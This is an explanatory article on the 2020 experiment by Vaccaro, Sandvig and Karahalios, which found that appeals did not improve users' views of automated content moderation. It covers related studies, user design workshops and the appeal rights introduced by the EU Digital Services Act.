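# How users experience contesting algorithmic content moderation: the 2020 study by Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios

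## What did the study test, and how?

Social media platforms moderate content by removing or restricting posts and accounts under their rules, using software, people or both. Most platforms let users appeal, or ask for a decision to be reconsidered. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) reported an online experiment testing whether being able to appeal improves people's opinion of an automated system that has ruled against them. The researchers were surprised to find that none of the forms of appeal they tested improved opinions compared with having no appeal.

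Kristen Vaccaro was then finishing a doctorate in computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Karrie Karahalios supervised it, and Christian Sandvig sat on the doctoral committee. In the dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), Vaccaro discussed appeals alongside two other ways to give users some influence over automated systems. One was the familiar control setting, such as a switch that adjusts a news feed. The other was contestability, which means designing a system so that the people it affects can challenge and shape how it makes decisions, rather than only have one decision reviewed.

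### How platforms remove content and hear appeals

A post usually comes up for moderation because software flags it or another user reports it. In most cases a human moderator then reviews it, according to Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, although some platforms switched to almost entirely automated review during the COVID-19 pandemic. On Reddit and in Facebook groups, volunteers do much of the work, including writing and enforcing their communities' rules and hearing complaints. Reddit's volunteers permanently banned more than 4.9 million users in 2021. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) calculate in *AppealMod* that if only one in twenty of those users appealed, moderators would have roughly 250,000 appeals to handle.

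Moderation errors are common enough to matter, and they affect some groups more than others. Instagram's own researchers found that its systems were 50% more likely to automatically disable the accounts of Black, Indigenous and other users of colour. When the writer Ijeoma Oluo posted screenshots of racist messages people had sent her, the platform suspended her account.

An appeal is the standard remedy. At the time of the experiment, users usually clicked a button to request a review and later received the final decision by email. Most appeal systems gave them no space to explain themselves. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, lists correcting mistakes first among the purposes of appeals, and adds that appeals give users a voice and show a platform how well people understand its policies.

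### Why an appeal is not yet contestability

Facebook once required people to use their "real name", as it would appear on a credit card, driver's licence or student card. Its enforcement software systematically suspended Native American users with surnames such as Lone Hill or Brown Eyes. Facebook eventually restored the name of one of them, Lance Brown Eyes, and many others appealed against their suspensions, but Facebook did not change the software, which kept flagging people with similar names. "They let me change my name back, but what about you," Brown Eyes asked other Native Americans in an interview with the *Washington Post*. Facebook changed the process only after the community went to the press.

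Brown Eyes got what an appeal can give, but even a careful review of his account would have left in place the rule and the software that were at fault. Vaccaro and colleagues use the case to introduce contestability, which they define, following earlier work, as "mechanisms for users to understand, construct, shape and challenge model predictions". They stress that these mechanisms belong inside the system, so that users' objections feed into the next version of the decision process. People whose names the software kept rejecting would then have had some way to get the test itself changed without finding a reporter.

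Other researchers define contestability differently. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) treats appeals as "post-hoc contestability" and contrasts them with contestability by design. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, use "contestability" only for systems that experts correct interactively, and call the provision of appeals "contestation". They also draw a comparison with Australian administrative law, under which a person can have a government decision reviewed and get redress, while an ombudsman can investigate faults that no single case would reveal. They suggest that outside audits may play the ombudsman's role for algorithms.

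The 2020 experiment varied appeals, a more modest remedy than full contestability and one that platforms already offered in some form. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios wanted to learn about contestability, and they end with suggestions for designing it, but they tested only appeals. A poor result for appeals therefore doesn't show that fuller contestability would also do poorly, and could even be a reason to try it.

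### What earlier work had found

Vaccaro and Karahalios had already examined algorithmic appeals in a 2017 workshop paper. They looked at how people get decisions reviewed in the courts, credit scoring and insurance claims, and at the difficulties an appeal against an algorithm would probably face. As Lyons and colleagues summarise the argument, people need to understand an algorithm's decision to contest it, but they also need a system that supports the appeal.

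A court case from Houston illustrates the first half of that argument. The school district used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and dismiss some of them. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that this violated due process, because the company behind the system kept its code and methods secret and the teachers could not meaningfully challenge the result.

Sarah Myers West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, surveyed 519 users who had experienced content moderation on social media. Of these, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Among those who had appealed, some said the platform had told them they could appeal but not how. Others never got an answer, got no resolution, or could not reach a human being. Among those who had not appealed, some said they did not know how or did not expect a reply. Such complaints have continued. Carolina Are (2025), in *‘Dysfunctional’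 appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, studied users who had tried to recover content or accounts through the two platforms' automated appeals, and found gaps that leave room for discrimination.

Myers West's survey showed that many people disliked the appeals they had been through. It could not show whether those appeals had made matters better or worse, because users chose whether to appeal. Those who did may well have been angrier than those who didn't, or more certain they were right. To separate the effect of the appeal from the effect of losing a post, researchers need to compare people's reactions to the same kind of decision with and without an appeal.

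### Why researchers expected appeals to help

Procedural justice is the theory, based on research findings, that people judge a decision by how it was reached as well as by what was decided. According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), a legitimate way to contest a decision should make the procedure seem fairer. That can make the outcome seem fairer too, and it can affect whether people accept the decision and what they think of the organisation behind it. If this holds for moderation, a platform that offers such appeals could gain some goodwill even from users whose posts stay down.

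The theory also gives a reason to compare several kinds of appeal. People regard an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it than when somebody new does. By that reasoning, an appeal against a software decision should seem fairer if a person reviews it than if the same software does. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, also gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions and to obtain human intervention.

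Some evidence also came from an experiment in which an algorithm proposed how to share out goods within a group. Participants found the outcome fairer when they could correct or appeal its proposal. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the improvement to people coming to see the inherent limits of any such decision. The parallel with moderation is loose, because those participants had real power over the result and were settling matters among themselves, whereas a moderated user faces a company that wrote the rules and also decides the appeal.

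Vaccaro's own work gave another reason for optimism about appeals. Experiments in Vaccaro's dissertation found that control settings made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked, so perhaps an appeal that changes nothing can satisfy people too. That analogy looks weaker now. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), a team that included Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, had 762 people browse a Twitter feed with a working control setting, a placebo setting or none, and found a much smaller placebo effect than the one first reported.

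### The experiment

Participants responded online to hypothetical scenarios, so no real posts or accounts were at stake. In each scenario, an automated decision went against the user. The researchers compared several forms of appeal with a baseline that offered none. Some participants could add an explanation to their appeal, either to defend the behaviour in question or to supply context, which most real appeal systems did not allow. As Atreja and colleagues point out, the final outcome was unfavourable to the user in every case, so nothing participants wrote could change it.

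The researchers then looked at four perceptions, which they abbreviate to FACT: how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the algorithmic decisions, and how much control they felt they had. These ratings measure people's experience, so they can't show how often the software was right or whether an appeal would have caught its mistakes. Someone who has just lost a post may find even a careful system arbitrary, and users may not notice a system's bias if they never hear about the other people it has affected.

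The paper's abstract describes the experiment as large-scale but doesn't give the number of participants, the appeal designs tested or the wording of the four measures. The missing sample size matters most for a null result, because a small sample can easily miss a modest benefit.

Because every appeal failed, any improvement over the baseline would have had to come from the appeal process itself, as procedural justice theory predicts. If some participants had won, they might have rated the system more highly simply because they had won, and the researchers could not have told this apart from an effect of the procedure. The drawback is that the experiment tested only unsuccessful appeals. In practice some appeals succeed, and the prospect of success is a large part of why people appeal. Atreja and colleagues raise this point when they call for tests of appeal processes in real settings, citing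 earlier evidence that moderation outcomes affect how satisfied people are with the process.

Scenarios let the researchers present the same kind of decision to many people, presumably including some who would never have appealed on their own, and so avoid the self-selection that limits a survey of past appellants. But a person who imagines losing an account has less at stake than Lance Brown Eyes had, and may feel less relief at getting a hearing, or less anger when it changes nothing. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower the ratings.

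Besides collecting ratings, the researchers qualitatively analysed the text of the appeals, looking at how people argued and what they argued against. This analysis depends less on the four measures, because participants could object to things the ratings didn't cover, and many went well beyond the decision they were appealing.

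## Did any form of appeal make the decision seem fairer?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that no form of appeal improved on the baseline in perceived fairness, accountability, trustworthiness or control. Fairness ratings also did not differ between the appeal processes, as Atreja and colleagues note, even though people who had room to explain themselves actively used it. The result is more puzzling because users say they want human review of automated decisions, a contrast Vaccaro draws in the dissertation.

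The researchers give no effect sizes and suggest no cause in the paper's abstract. Other experiments help narrow down the cause, once it is clear how much a result like this can rule out.

### What a null result can rule out

A null result means that researchers found no difference larger than chance could easily produce. A real difference may still exist, and whether an experiment would detect it depends mostly on the number of participants.

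Suppose that 100 people can appeal and another 100 cannot. Researchers usually express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual ratings spread around their average. Here, the chance error in the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 times that error, or 0.4 standard deviations. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is 0.6 of a point.

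If an appeal raised ratings by half as much, the study would fail to detect the effect about 70% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require nearly 400 people per group.

The 2020 experiment compared several forms of appeal with the baseline on four ratings. Running many tests raises the risk of a false positive, so researchers often require stronger evidence from each one, which makes small effects even harder to detect. A large benefit, however, would have had many chances to show up. The four ratings are probably correlated, so they don't amount to four independent tests, but a large and general improvement from appeals still looks unlikely.

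### A loan experiment in which appeals did help

The best evidence that an appeal can make a decision seem fairer comes from Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose online loan application a bank had rejected. They varied whether participants read an explanation of the decision, and whether the process was fully automated or had a bank employee check cases in which the software had low confidence.

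The researchers also varied what Kim could do about the rejection. One group read that Kim could object and add information, and that the same system would then reconsider. Another read that Kim could ask a new human reviewer to make a fresh decision using the original information. A third group read that Kim could not appeal because of time constraints.

Both appeals raised procedural fairness scores, which averaged seven ratings of how the bank had reached its decision. The option to appeal accounted for about 14% of the variation in those scores that the other factors left unexplained. Since the two appeals scored about equally well, this equates to an increase of roughly 0.85 standard deviations over having no appeal. An experiment with only 25 people per group would usually detect an effect that large. If moderation appeals had worked as well as loan appeals, a large-scale experiment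 would almost certainly have detected it, so a shortage of participants is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies.

Part of this is explained by what the researchers measured. One of the seven ratings was "correctability", which is close to a measure of whether an appeal exists. It showed by far the largest gain, which Yurrita and colleagues call somewhat unsurprising. They also asked a single question about overall fairness, which seems closer to the fairness rating in the 2020 study. People who gave high procedural scores tended to give high overall scores, but the team did not directly test whether an appeal raised overall fairness scores.

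The comparison group may have added to the effect. Its members read that the bank would not hear an appeal because it lacked time, and this could have made their ratings lower than if appeals had not been mentioned.

The most important difference may be that nobody decided Kim's appeal. Participants in the loan study judged a bank that had only offered an appeal, while those in the moderation study judged a system that had offered one and still ruled against them. People may well value the option to appeal but stop valuing it once their appeal fails.

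Human involvement in the original loan decision made no detectable difference. The data were about seven times as likely if human oversight had no effect on procedural fairness as if it had one, which is moderate evidence of no effect. Yet when answering in their own words, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement. The researchers suggest that people may think of a decision-maker as either human or not human, and so still see a decision as made by software even if an employee sometimes checks the software's decisions.

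### Does losing outweigh the procedure?

Users who have lost a post may care so much about the loss that they hardly notice the procedure. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) compared the influence of outcome and process. They showed 93 American Facebook users real posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers assigned the decision at random and varied who had supposedly made it: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants gave the process five ratings, including trustworthiness and fairness, which the researchers added into a legitimacy score from 5 to 25.

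Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Each one-point increase in a participant's agreement with the decision raised the score by about 1.9 points, roughly as much as replacing the lowest-rated process with the highest-rated one.

Procedural justice theory also predicts that a good process makes a bad outcome easier to accept. Pan and colleagues found little sign of this, since agreement with the decision mattered about equally whoever had made it, though a study with 93 participants could have missed a modest effect. They had also deliberately picked posts that people disagreed about, which made opinions about the outcome more likely to matter. Their participants had no posts of their own at stake, and someone who has lost their own account presumably cares even more about the result.

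None of this quite explains the null result. A bad outcome should lower ratings in every group, with or without an appeal, but that alone would not remove a difference between the groups. The difference could disappear if ratings fell so low that the scale left little room for it, or if people were too annoyed to think about the procedure. Ratings clustered near the bottom in every group would suggest the first explanation.

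Losing an appeal might also matter because it gives the user a second refusal, which a user with no appeal never gets. That refusal could cancel any goodwill from the chance to appeal, leaving the average rating where it started. An experiment could check this by asking some people for their ratings before they hear the result of the appeal and others afterwards. If the ratings rose and then fell back, the appeal would have had an effect that a single measurement at the end could not detect.

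### Does an appeal give people a voice?

Another explanation is that people had a chance to speak but saw no sign that anyone had listened. In research on procedural justice, "voice" means being able to express one's views during the process. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), on how users report other people's posts, cites Ma and Kou's finding that YouTube creators linked the fairness of moderation to having their voice involved in the decision.

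In the loan experiment, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, on a scale from −3 to 3. It rose to −0.81 when Kim could object and add information, and to −0.65 when Kim could ask for a human reviewer. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome rose less, from −1.69 to −1.21 and −1.30 with the same two appeals. In every group, though, people on average disagreed that Kim had a voice or any influence.

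A 2022 experiment by Lyons and other researchers suggests a larger role for voice. According to Yurrita and colleagues, each participant in that experiment judged several ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision, and people thought the review was fairest when they could submit new information. Their written comments suggested that it seemed fairer because it gave them a voice. When they had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who the reviewer was.

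Yurrita and colleagues point out that people can prefer one appeal to another without thinking better of the system that offers it. Lyons's participants could also compare the appeals directly. Yurrita and colleagues showed each person only one version, so participants had nothing to compare it with, and found no difference in procedural fairness between their two appeals. Real users are mostly in the same position, since they see only the appeal their platform offers.

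The voice explanation fits the 2020 result fairly well. If people want evidence that somebody considered their argument, a text box followed by another bare refusal won't provide it. Of the 267 loan participants, 47 asked for a way to discuss or negotiate the decision with a human. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to keep the outcome the same and vary only the reply, giving some people a bare refusal and others a response to their points. Neither the loan study nor Pan and colleagues' experiment did this.

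### Can distrust of Facebook explain it?

The quotation in the paper's title, "At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants", suggests a more pessimistic explanation. People who believe this may see any appeal as being for show. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios later raised a similar idea about feed controls. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), written with Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, they suggested that low trust might cause a "nocebo effect", in which people get less from a setting because they expect it to be useless. They left this for future research and did not test it.

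The loan study is consistent with this explanation, because its participants were judging an unnamed bank they had no history with. But it is only weak evidence, because the loan study differed from the moderation study in many other ways.

Pan and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Their participants were judging moderation on Facebook and still rated expert panels above algorithms, so distrust had not made them indifferent to how the platform decides. If the company were the main problem, handing decisions to outsiders should help, but juries of users, which the researchers considered highly independent of the platform, scored about the same as algorithms.

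Distrust may still matter more for appeals than for first decisions, since users who appeal are asking the company to admit a mistake. A simple test would be to show the same appeal to some people under Facebook's name and to others under an invented platform's name.

Passing an appeal from software to a paid contractor may also mean giving it to a reviewer whom many users consider more biased. When Pan and colleagues asked participants which process was the most impartial, 51% chose the algorithm and only 9% the paid contractor. Nearly half named the contractor as the least impartial.

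### Was the experiment too artificial?

The artificial setting cannot be the whole explanation, because people can still respond to procedure in such settings. An imaginary decision has low stakes, and one short session gives people little time to form an opinion of a system. But the loan experiment was also online and imaginary, with a median completion time of under eight minutes, and it produced a large effect. Pan and colleagues also found differences between processes in a 15-minute survey.

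Using an imaginary scenario may still have changed the kind of response people gave. Yurrita and colleagues told their story about a third person because people judge fairness differently when they themselves win or lose, and they warn that participants might have reacted differently if they had been the ones refused a loan. By that reasoning, appeals might look worse to people with something at stake. A study of Instagram's and TikTok's appeals found gaps that give little reason to think real appeals satisfy people better than imaginary ones, though like Myers West's survey, it cannot show what difference the appeals themselves made.

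### Why did useless feed controls seem to work?

In the 2018 study *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro found that feed controls satisfied people whether or not they worked. According to Hsu and colleagues, a placebo slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. No form of appeal in the 2020 study appears to have had a similar effect.

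Unlike people whose appeals are rejected, people using a slider are never told they have lost. When the feed in the 2018 study did not match what they had asked for, people often took responsibility themselves, whether the control was real or random. They are much less likely to do that after a rejected appeal, because someone else has plainly made the decision. The benefit of controls also seemed to depend on the setting. In their own feeds, people's use of existing controls had little effect on their satisfaction, and they often resorted to tricks such as scrolling quickly.

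Later research has made the contrast less striking. In their 2025 repeat of the test, with a more representative sample, Hsu and colleagues estimated that a control raised satisfaction by only 0.13 points on the same scale, with a 96% probability that the increase was below 0.45 points. Follow-up experiments with Twitter users found a similarly small effect. The effect may have been larger in the earlier study because it showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider brought up new ones, and people may have been pleased to have more to read.

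The small benefit appeared only among people who used a slider, and fewer than a third of those who had one in the main experiment used it. Just clicking a button did not help, and neither did shuffling the feed. The researchers think expectations are the most likely cause, because people who expect a control to improve their feed are more inclined to use it and to see an improvement afterwards. An unfavourable decision would quickly disappoint any such expectation about an appeal. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, which covers 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, also casts doubt on the idea that people are easily fooled. Having a choice rarely made participants feel more likely to get the result they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

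The appeals result is therefore less anomalous than it seemed in 2020. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, an increase of 0.13 is a tenth of a standard deviation, and detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. An appeal could have improved people's opinions as much as the placebo slider did in 2025, and most experiments would not have detected it.

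## What did people object to, and what did they ask for?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that participants in the 2020 experiment who had space to explain themselves defended their behaviour and also objected to the decision itself, the purpose of moderation, the use of software to make decisions, and the system's inconsistency. The paper's abstract doesn't say how common each objection was.

### What the appeals challenged

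A user who objects only to the decision accepts the rule but says that the platform misapplied it. The design workshops that Vaccaro and colleagues reported in 2021 included one such case. After a man directed a racist slur at Francie Latour's two young sons while she was shopping, she repeated his words on Facebook to tell her friends what had happened. Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes. Someone in that position can explain that she was reporting abuse, and a reviewer can then restore the post without changing any rule.

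Other users object to the rule itself. After Tumblr changed its policy in 2018, its software began aggressively flagging adult content, and more than a fifth of the site's users left. Nyx Serafino, a gender-fluid sex worker, had found a community there by mixing art with adult material. If Serafino's posts broke the new rule, even an accurate review would not restore them.

How fair people find a removal depends heavily on the rule being enforced. In *Common sense or censorship* (2021), Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either hate speech or profanity, followed by a notice that the platform had removed it. On a seven-point scale, Americans rated the removal of hate speech 1.24 points fairer than the removal of profanity. The gap was 1.13 points in the Netherlands and 0.80 in Portugal. The participants were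 judging the removal of someone else's post, but their answers suggest that people judge a removal partly by whether they think the rule is worth enforcing.

People can object to automation even when the software gets a decision right. One workshop participant wanted platforms to disclose who had made their moderation technology and who else used it, because its makers could have built racism or sexism into it. Another pointed out that human moderators may have implicit biases too.

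Users who complain of inconsistency are comparing their treatment with other people's. Workshop participants had noticed that some users lost posts repeatedly, and one suspected that a first removal made further ones more likely. A reviewer who looks at a single post cannot check that suspicion, because it requires comparing many decisions. Most users can't either, since they know only about their own decisions and perhaps a few friends'.

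Consistency is also hard to achieve because it can conflict with attention to context. In workshops for *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), 33 practitioners from technology companies and civil society agreed that successful moderation is, among other things, both consistent and contextual. If Facebook restores Latour's post but removes another that uses the same words as an insult, it has considered context, but a user who notices only the words may think the decisions are inconsistent.

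### How many asked for a human?

Many people used their appeals to ask for a human review, but it is unclear how many. Citing the study, Atreja and colleagues write in one place that users "almost always" request one, and in another that "many" did so explicitly. Neither the study's abstract nor the abstract of Vaccaro's dissertation gives a figure; the latter mentions only "user calls for human review". "Many" is the safer description because it refers specifically to what people wrote in their appeals.

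People who ask for human review may want different things. One person may expect a human to understand a joke that software missed, while another may just want somebody to reply.

Naming a human moderator seems to make little difference by itself. Gonçalves and colleagues told some participants that a member of the platform's moderation team, called John, Joost or Pedro depending on the country, had removed the post, and told others that an algorithm called ModerHate had. They found no significant difference in perceived fairness, legitimacy or trust. When the notice gave no reason for the removal, participants rated the algorithm as slightly more transparent than the human, at 4.90 against 4.66 out of 7. When the notice gave a specific reason, both scored higher and the algorithm was no longer rated above the human.

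The researchers had expected people to find the algorithm less transparent. They suggest that once people have a reason for a decision, it matters less who made it. But the algorithm in their experiment had correctly identified an offensive post, and people tend to judge algorithms harshly for mistakes. Someone whose harmless post was removed has more cause to want a person to review it, so the result does not show that people were wrong to ask for human review.

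### Feeling powerless

The remark in the 2020 paper's title, that Facebook does what it wants, presumably comes from a participant. The complaint is about who has the power to decide. A user could believe that Facebook's software is accurate and its reviewers careful, and still think that nothing users say will change what the company does. One remark doesn't show how many participants felt this way, but other users have described something similar.

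In the workshops, one participant imagined Instagram telling users they could leave if they disliked its decisions, since it had 100 million others. Another rarely filed complaints because he never thought anyone would hear him. If many people feel as he does, a platform that judges its moderation by the number of appeals will miss much of the dissatisfaction.

Are's interviews are stronger evidence than an imaginary scenario, because the people interviewed had lost content or accounts on Instagram or TikTok. They worked or posted in fields such as activism, sex work, sex education and LGBTQIA+ self-expression. Are uses the metaphor of an "algorithmic cop, jury and judge" for a system in which software seems to fill every role. Transgender users and sex workers found it especially hard to recover their accounts through the platforms' own appeals, and Are also found loopholes that made fraud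 and scams possible. The interviews show that people can feel powerless after a real loss as well as an imagined one, although they cannot show how a typical appeal goes.

In *Commercial Versus Volunteer*, Cook, Patel and Wohn (2021) similarly concluded that users seem to feel powerless, based on a much larger survey of 902 American users of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube, Reddit and Twitch. Their evidence is thinner, because they describe no survey question directly about powerlessness. The closest evidence is participants' ratings of what users can do about toxic posts, such as blocking, reporting or shaming the offender. Participants rated blocking and reporting the most effective, but gave even these low ratings. These ratings also concern stopping other people's abuse, which is a different problem from getting one's own post back.

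### A form that shows what the reviewer will consider

Many users don't know what to say in an appeal or how to persuade a moderator. According to Atreja and colleagues, the 2020 study therefore proposed "scaffolding the appeal", or showing users what information the reviewer will consider, for instance in a structured form. For a post like Latour's, the form might include a question about whether she was quoting somebody and why, so that she wouldn't have to guess that these facts mattered.

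Such a form would help most when people are upset or have little practice arguing with institutions. One workshop participant said people facing a "blank slate" don't know where to start, and another said it is hard to find the right words when angry. If reviewers also use the factors on the form, their decisions may look less arbitrary.

An appeal form that asks only about the post gives users no place to say that they think the rule is wrong, distrust the software or have seen similar posts stay up. A platform could add a question about the rule and pass the answers to the people who write it. Without some sign that those people had read their answers, users would feel ignored again.

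### What people designed for themselves

In June 2020, Vaccaro and colleagues held nine online workshops to find out how people would redesign moderation. The 33 participants came from three groups that moderation had harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ users and artists. Two-thirds had experienced moderation themselves or heard about a friend's experience. Each workshop started from a real case, either Latour's, Serafino's or that of Betty Tompkins, a painter whose account Instagram suspended after she posted a catalogue page showing one of her explicit paintings.

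Participants first made a report card for the platform in their case, choosing which qualities to grade. Twenty of the 33 picked something related to inclusivity, 19 something related to competence and 14 something related to communication. Ten named transparency and only seven named fairness, although fairness was one of the four outcomes in the appeals experiment and transparency was not. The cases probably made inclusivity more prominent, but the report cards still suggest that the experiment's ratings may not have covered some of what people value in a moderation system.

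The participants considered four ways of influencing moderation: the existing appeal button, a structured form, a community forum, and a professional agent who would argue on the user's behalf. They then did two design exercises. First they designed a "magical mug" to help the person in their case, and then they designed any system they liked. The researchers grouped the results under representation, communication and compassion.

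Designs for representation gave users a part in moderation decisions. One participant suggested asking 10 or even 1,000 randomly chosen users whether Facebook should allow something. Others wanted votes, arbitration by vetted "super users", or an elected board that would help set standards and hear disputes. Many participants worried that moderators know too little about the communities they judge. One argued that most people would have known nothing about George Floyd if platforms had censored the footage. Another thought users would take criticism from friends more seriously than a deletion by Facebook, which they might blame on the algorithm.

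The participants also saw problems with representation, since a majority vote could silence a minority and a call for volunteers could attract extremists. Participants disagreed about whether people outside a group could ever judge its posts. Vaccaro and colleagues add that treating communities differently would make moderation look even less consistent, and that sharing out decisions would make it harder to hold anyone responsible for mistakes. Members of under-represented communities might also have to look at more than their share of traumatic material. Users might not think better of the result either, since juries of users scored about the same as algorithms in the experiment that compared moderation processes on Facebook.

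On communication, participants wanted a way to reach somebody and help with what to say. They wanted to phone, text or video-call a moderator, and some wanted to contact someone above the moderators. In one design, users would pour their worries into a mug. The worries would evaporate and reappear in the mugs of Instagram's board, which would keep filling until the board discussed them. Another participant wanted both sides to present evidence, so that an artist could show that her work inspired people and Instagram could show how the work had hurt someone.

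Some of this demand came from the exercise itself. Many participants designed help with arguments, but the instructions for the mug had encouraged them to think about how a structured form can help someone know what to say.

One participant complained that Instagram tells people they have broken its guidelines without saying how, or how to avoid doing it again. Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment supports that complaint. A notice that merely linked to the guidelines made the removal seem less fair, and the moderator less trustworthy, than a notice with no explanation. The drop in perceived fairness occurred mostly when the moderator was an algorithm. Giving a specific reason made the process seem more transparent but did not make the removal seem fairer, so better explanations may address only some of users' objections. Workshop participants also warned that a platform could hide behind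 technical language while appearing to explain itself.

Compassion was the most common theme, which surprised the researchers. Participants asked for moderators with more emotional intelligence, for links to counselling, and for ways to connect people with family and friends after a removal. One participant had been trained as a college resident adviser to say "I see you, I hear you", and she wanted moderators to do the same. An artist said he was in shock for two or three days after a platform suspended him. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that platforms seem to design moderation mainly with malicious users in mind, and that many participants simply wanted platforms to recognise the harm their mistakes cause.

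The theme is perhaps less surprising because the mug was meant to help someone through a bad experience. But it does point to a limit of appeals. Only two of Latour's friends had responded before Facebook deleted her post. A successful appeal could have restored the post, but too late to get her the support she was looking for that day.

Participants doubted that platforms would pay for many of these changes. One said that the profit motive "trumps compassion all the time". Blackwell, drawing on the views of people who work in moderation, also finds that corporate incentives conflict with the public interest, and criticises chronic underinvestment in user safety. For the final design in the 2020 workshops, the researchers set this difficulty aside by telling participants to imagine that the platform supported their ideas.

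### Do users want to take part?

The survey of 902 users seems at first to contradict the workshops. On platforms where the company moderates, participants wanted it to take more responsibility for posts than they thought it already did. For comments, they also wanted to reduce the burden on ordinary users. Cook, Patel and Wohn conclude that people want platforms to take care of them and don't want to get involved themselves, which leaves little demand for juries or elected boards.

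However, the two studies covered different problems. The survey was about dealing with toxic content, most of which other people post, while the workshops started from cases where moderation itself had caused harm. Someone may want Facebook to deal with racist abuse and still want a say when it deletes her post describing that abuse.

The samples also differed. Workshop participants gave up two hours to discuss moderation, while survey respondents, recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks, took nine minutes on average. We can't tell from either group what share of users would serve on a jury. Even in the workshops, one participant thought nobody would use the platform if everybody had to take part.

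Some of the ideas would give users influence without requiring much work from them. Several groups wanted platforms to allow posts that break the current guidelines, but show them only to people who had agreed to see such material. This would partly satisfy users who object to the guidelines, though it would not protect people from posts that harm them even if they never see them, such as one exposing their address. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest letting users choose an outside organisation to moderate content in areas it understands. A painter could have an arts organisation decide whether a nude counts as art, without sitting on a jury or leaving the question to Instagram.

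## Do today's appeal systems answer these complaints?

At the end of 2026, Instagram users in the European Union whose posts are removed have rights that did not exist when Vaccaro and colleagues ran their experiment. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions, handle complaints about them and cooperate when a user asks an outside body to review them. Users elsewhere mostly depend on what the platform chooses to offer.

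These rights help most with the simplest of the four objections, that the platform got one decision wrong. They help much less when people object to the rule, the software or inconsistent treatment.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The platform must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule it applied, and why the post broke it. It must also disclose whether it used software to find the post or decide what to do about it, and explain how the user can challenge the decision. A bare link to the guidelines, like the one that made removals seem less fair in Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment, would not be enough.

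Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong, and must give reasons for its answer either way. It must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This limit applies only to the complaint, so software can still make the original decision alone. It is also unclear how much a person has to do, so a platform might have software propose an answer to each complaint and an employee approve it in seconds.

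Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement, and the user can still go to court. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that eleven such bodies were operating by September 2026. All were free to users, and the platform paid the fees regardless of which side won.

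### Getting one decision corrected

In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. For instance, they could not attach a document proving that a Facebook page was theirs.

Meta, which owns both platforms, has since agreed to change this. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission announced, in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, that it had made Meta's commitments legally binding and given the company four months to carry them out. Meta will add a text box for explanations and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

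The agreement spares Meta a possible fine. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that a Commission spokesperson said changes to design and behaviour were exactly what the law was for. The Commission also told her that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission has no other case open on Meta's moderation or complaint handling.

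A text box should help Meta's reviewers catch mistakes, but it may not improve users' opinion of the company. Participants in the 2020 study who could explain themselves rated the system no higher. However, their appeals could never succeed, whereas some appeals to Meta presumably will. Much also depends on who reads the explanation. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, wants Meta to say who will examine the evidence and how much of the review it will automate. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

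If Meta rejects the complaint, the user can turn to a body such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. The centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, and overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

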